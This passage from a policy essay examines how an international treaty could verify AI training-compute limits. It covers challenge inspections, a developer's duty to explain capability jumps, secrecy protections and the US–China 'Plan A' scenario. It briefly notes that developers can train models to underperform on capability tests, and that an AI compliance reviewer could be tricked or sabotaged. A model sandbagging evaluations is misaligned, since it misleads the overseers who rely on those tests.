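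Suppose seismologists recorded 100 unexplained events a year, ten of which were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Seismologists could supply numbers like these, but their science couldn't determine which chance was high enough. Daley calls both governments' figures political judgments.

Daley expects compute limits to provoke the same kind of dispute as a nuclear test ban did, this time over how large a hidden run the verifier must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. Opponents of a test ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but they assumed it would be easy to achieve in practice. Opponents of a compute cap could similarly treat every possible evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

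Daley proposes that the parties test the methods together before their positions harden, agree on threat models in advance, and publish ranges of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades. An AI version would need short, repeated rounds. In one useful exercise, modeled on the 1988 experiment, each side would train a model with a known amount of compute while the other watched, and both would then try to estimate the compute from test scores alone.

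### From a surprising model to an inspection

A surprising model can at least start an inquiry. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the first state can ask an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

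The procedure has two weaknesses when the only evidence is a surprising model. An inspection needs a location, and test scores don't show where the hidden chips are. Inspectors could secure the records at the developer's declared data centre, but a run at an undeclared site might have left no trace there. The questions that come before an inspection are therefore more useful: what the new method is, how much of the gain it accounts for, when the staff discovered it and which experiments convinced them.

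The other weakness is that the Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, the accused state has no such veto, and the council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this rule works.

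The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The test-based detector described earlier raised false alarms on 38% of histories with no acceleration, so a verifier that sent inspectors after every alarm would soon reach the limit and have no inspections left to follow up a whistleblower's tip.

### Who has to explain

An agreement could require the developer to explain a surprising result, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. The duty has to be limited to something an honest developer can do, such as demonstrating that its method works. Even an honest developer can't prove that no undeclared chips exist.

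It would be fair to ask the developer to train two scaling ladders in front of inspectors, one for its own method and one for a standard method. In the earlier illustration, this comparison explained 4.6× of a sixfold gain, and counting rules could account for the rest. The training runs would occupy a thousand H100s for about five days, so the developer couldn't organise, run and analyse them within the draft's five-day limit. It would have to send documents first and experimental results later.

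Dated records would make it harder for a developer to invent an explanation for a capability jump. Scher's catalogue includes a rule that high-risk organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of their computing work, and give inspectors selected records on request. A developer could also record its code in a cryptographically signed ledger. If the developer attributes a gain to a discovery made in March, the ledger should contain the code from March.

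A developer may refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. The draft treaty goes further by requiring owners to switch off a set of chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how it is used, even if nobody has found any wrongdoing.

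This rule gives developers a strong reason to make their work easy to check. It also means that an honest company can lose its data centre because the inspectors' methods aren't good enough. I expect states to accept the rule more readily for chips, which their owners can show to inspectors, than for an algorithm that took years to develop.

### Showing a method without giving it away

A developer's refusal to publish its method is weak evidence of cheating. Refusing to show the method to inspectors who can keep it confidential is stronger evidence, but only if the developer has good reason to trust them.

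Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also reveals the other's weaknesses. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed under a limit might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises training. So the inspected side restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and the other side then asks for more access. Daley wants a monitoring system whose owners can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is still conjecture that this could work against a determined state.

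Scher suggests having an AI system read a developer's code and report only findings about compliance. The same approach could work for checking a claimed innovation. The developer would load its method onto a cluster that both sides trust, which would run the small-scale comparison and show the inspectors only the measured gain. The inspectors would need to be sure that the cluster ran the code used for the real model, and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI reviewer. Even the measured gain would reveal something, because a rival that learns a fourfold improvement is possible knows it's worth looking for.

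The draft treaty protects secrets inconsistently. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may report only what is relevant to the agreement. But the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so an American company that explained its method to that body would also be disclosing it to China. For confidential disclosure to work, the treaty would need an exception for methods.

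### Keeping the expected figure current

The draft permits supervised runs below 10²⁴ FLOP partly so that the technical body can follow any algorithmic progress that happens despite the treaty. The body can test the resulting models and use the results to revise the FLOP limits. If a change is urgent, the body's director can make it immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must agree.

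These supervised runs could provide a calibration for AI, as the measured explosions did for Semipalatinsk, and could keep it up to date. The verifier would know each model's true compute, so it could calculate the current relation between compute and capability without relying on anybody's declaration. It would also learn about new methods in confidence. If a second company later showed the same unexplained gain, the verifier might recognise the cause and not accuse the company of hiding compute.

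The baseline would still miss some gains, because a developer with a secret method has no reason to use it in a supervised run. Some gains also appear only in larger runs. Under a looser cap, like the 10²⁵ in the running example, the verifier would therefore need some supervised runs close to the cap. Under the draft itself, supervised runs can use only techniques on an approved list, so they would mostly measure how well old methods perform.

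### False accusations and missed violations

How sure a verifier should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a party is cheating, F the harm of taking a step against an honest party, and M the harm of failing to take it against a cheat. The step is worth taking if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

The ratios below are invented, but they show how much the required probability varies.

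| Step | F compared with M | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Inspect a site | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Impose sanctions | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Destroy a data centre | 19 to 1 | 95% |

In the earlier calculation, a flag from test scores raised the probability of cheating from 5% to about 11%. That is easily enough to justify questions and just enough to justify an inspection. A failed reproduction by a developer who had shared everything raised the probability from 20% to 82%. On these ratios, that would be enough to justify sanctions but not an attack.

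False accusations do more damage than the table suggests. The American charges of the 1980s became a reason not to ratify the treaty that would have corrected them. A developer that expects to be accused whenever its models improve may hide its best ones, and the verifier would lose that evidence. After a few mistaken accusations, other governments may not believe a correct one.

Missed violations can be even worse. Scher and colleagues think that an artificial superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, which would make M enormous. If M were a hundred times larger, the threshold for destroying a data centre would fall from 95% to 16%, not far above the probability that a test score alone can produce. The draft does allow military strikes against AI facilities as a last resort. A strike must rest on credible evidence, but a single state can launch one, and the Executive Council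 reviews it afterwards. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Daley warns that finding a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A surprising capability always shows up after the model has been trained, so spending a few days on questions won't make that model more dangerous. But any hidden chips will still be running. The 6,400 H100s that could explain the sixfold gap would add about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, more than the whole declared run, so the questions need a deadline.

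### When the agreement restricts research too

All of this assumes that inventing a better algorithm is legal, but the draft treaty bans both training that exceeds the FLOP limits and research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but necessary. They argue that a FLOP cap alone becomes less effective as methods improve, until inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which may be impossible and which they consider wrong in any case.

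If a treaty banned both algorithmic research and hidden compute, a verifier who saw a capability jump could conclude that somebody had broken one of the rules, even without knowing which one. Inspectors would also check the code of supervised runs for unfamiliar techniques and treat them as evidence of banned research. This would catch a developer that invented a method on a few secret chips and then needed a large, monitored cluster to use it.

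Some lawful explanations for the jump would remain. The draft's list of restricted training methods covers data selection and data generation, but not prompting or other techniques that don't change the model's parameters. A model could therefore improve because its developer found a better way to use it. A company might also have discovered its method before the treaty and kept it secret. Unless the treaty required companies to declare such methods at the start, inspectors would have trouble distinguishing them from new research.

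The verifier would also still need to know which violation had occurred, because finding hidden compute would mean looking for thousands of chips, while finding hidden research might mean looking for a few people with eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

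The ban also weakens the duty to explain. Under a compute cap, an honest developer can clear itself by showing inspectors its method, but under a research ban, doing so would admit a violation. The developer therefore has a strong reason to say nothing or invent another story. The draft asks states to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, which would probably need to come with a promise not to punish people who report promptly.

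Scher warns that governments could use these verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. It's also hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, so officials would often have to guess whether it should be restricted.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the deal has the two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. They then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

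In the scenario, regulators slow algorithmic progress and let training compute grow, so that most improvement comes from larger runs. They prefer compute because inspectors can count chips, while a secret project can copy an algorithm. The plan also requires "total research transparency", under which frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

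This would make a surprising model much easier to investigate. The developer couldn't cite commercial secrecy, and anyone with enough chips could check whether the published recipe produced the claimed gain. A model above the ceiling would also break the rules whether its capability came from better algorithms or hidden compute. But the verifier would need tests to show that a model was above the ceiling, and developers can train models to underperform on tests.

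Hidden compute would still be possible under Plan A, which estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the remaining 1.5% is a share of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted, about 300,000 would be untraced, nearly fifty times as many as the hidden run in the example would need. Plan A accepts this because it calculates that a secret project of that size would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

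One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks regulating algorithms might slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that companies willing to bend the rules would gain from it. The commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new data set. Academics feel that its model has become smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time American regulators raise the matter with Indian ones, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

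Another commenter objects that publishing methods would spread any very efficient algorithm to everyone and wants penalties for sharing such ideas. Someone on the project's side replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different risk. If the deal holds back software while the world builds enormous numbers of chips, a collapse of the deal would leave developers with far more compute for a sudden burst of AI progress. To address this, the plan would give each country a way to destroy the other's newly built chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how governments would see all computing work but including no procedures for making decisions. That would matter a great deal for an ambiguous model, because the two countries might disagree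 about the same evidence.

A third commenter on the announcement would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue, expecting the shortage of compute to slow it. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Limits on chips would be easier to enforce than limits on ideas, but because better algorithms would be legal again, the verifier would still have to distinguish them from hidden chips.
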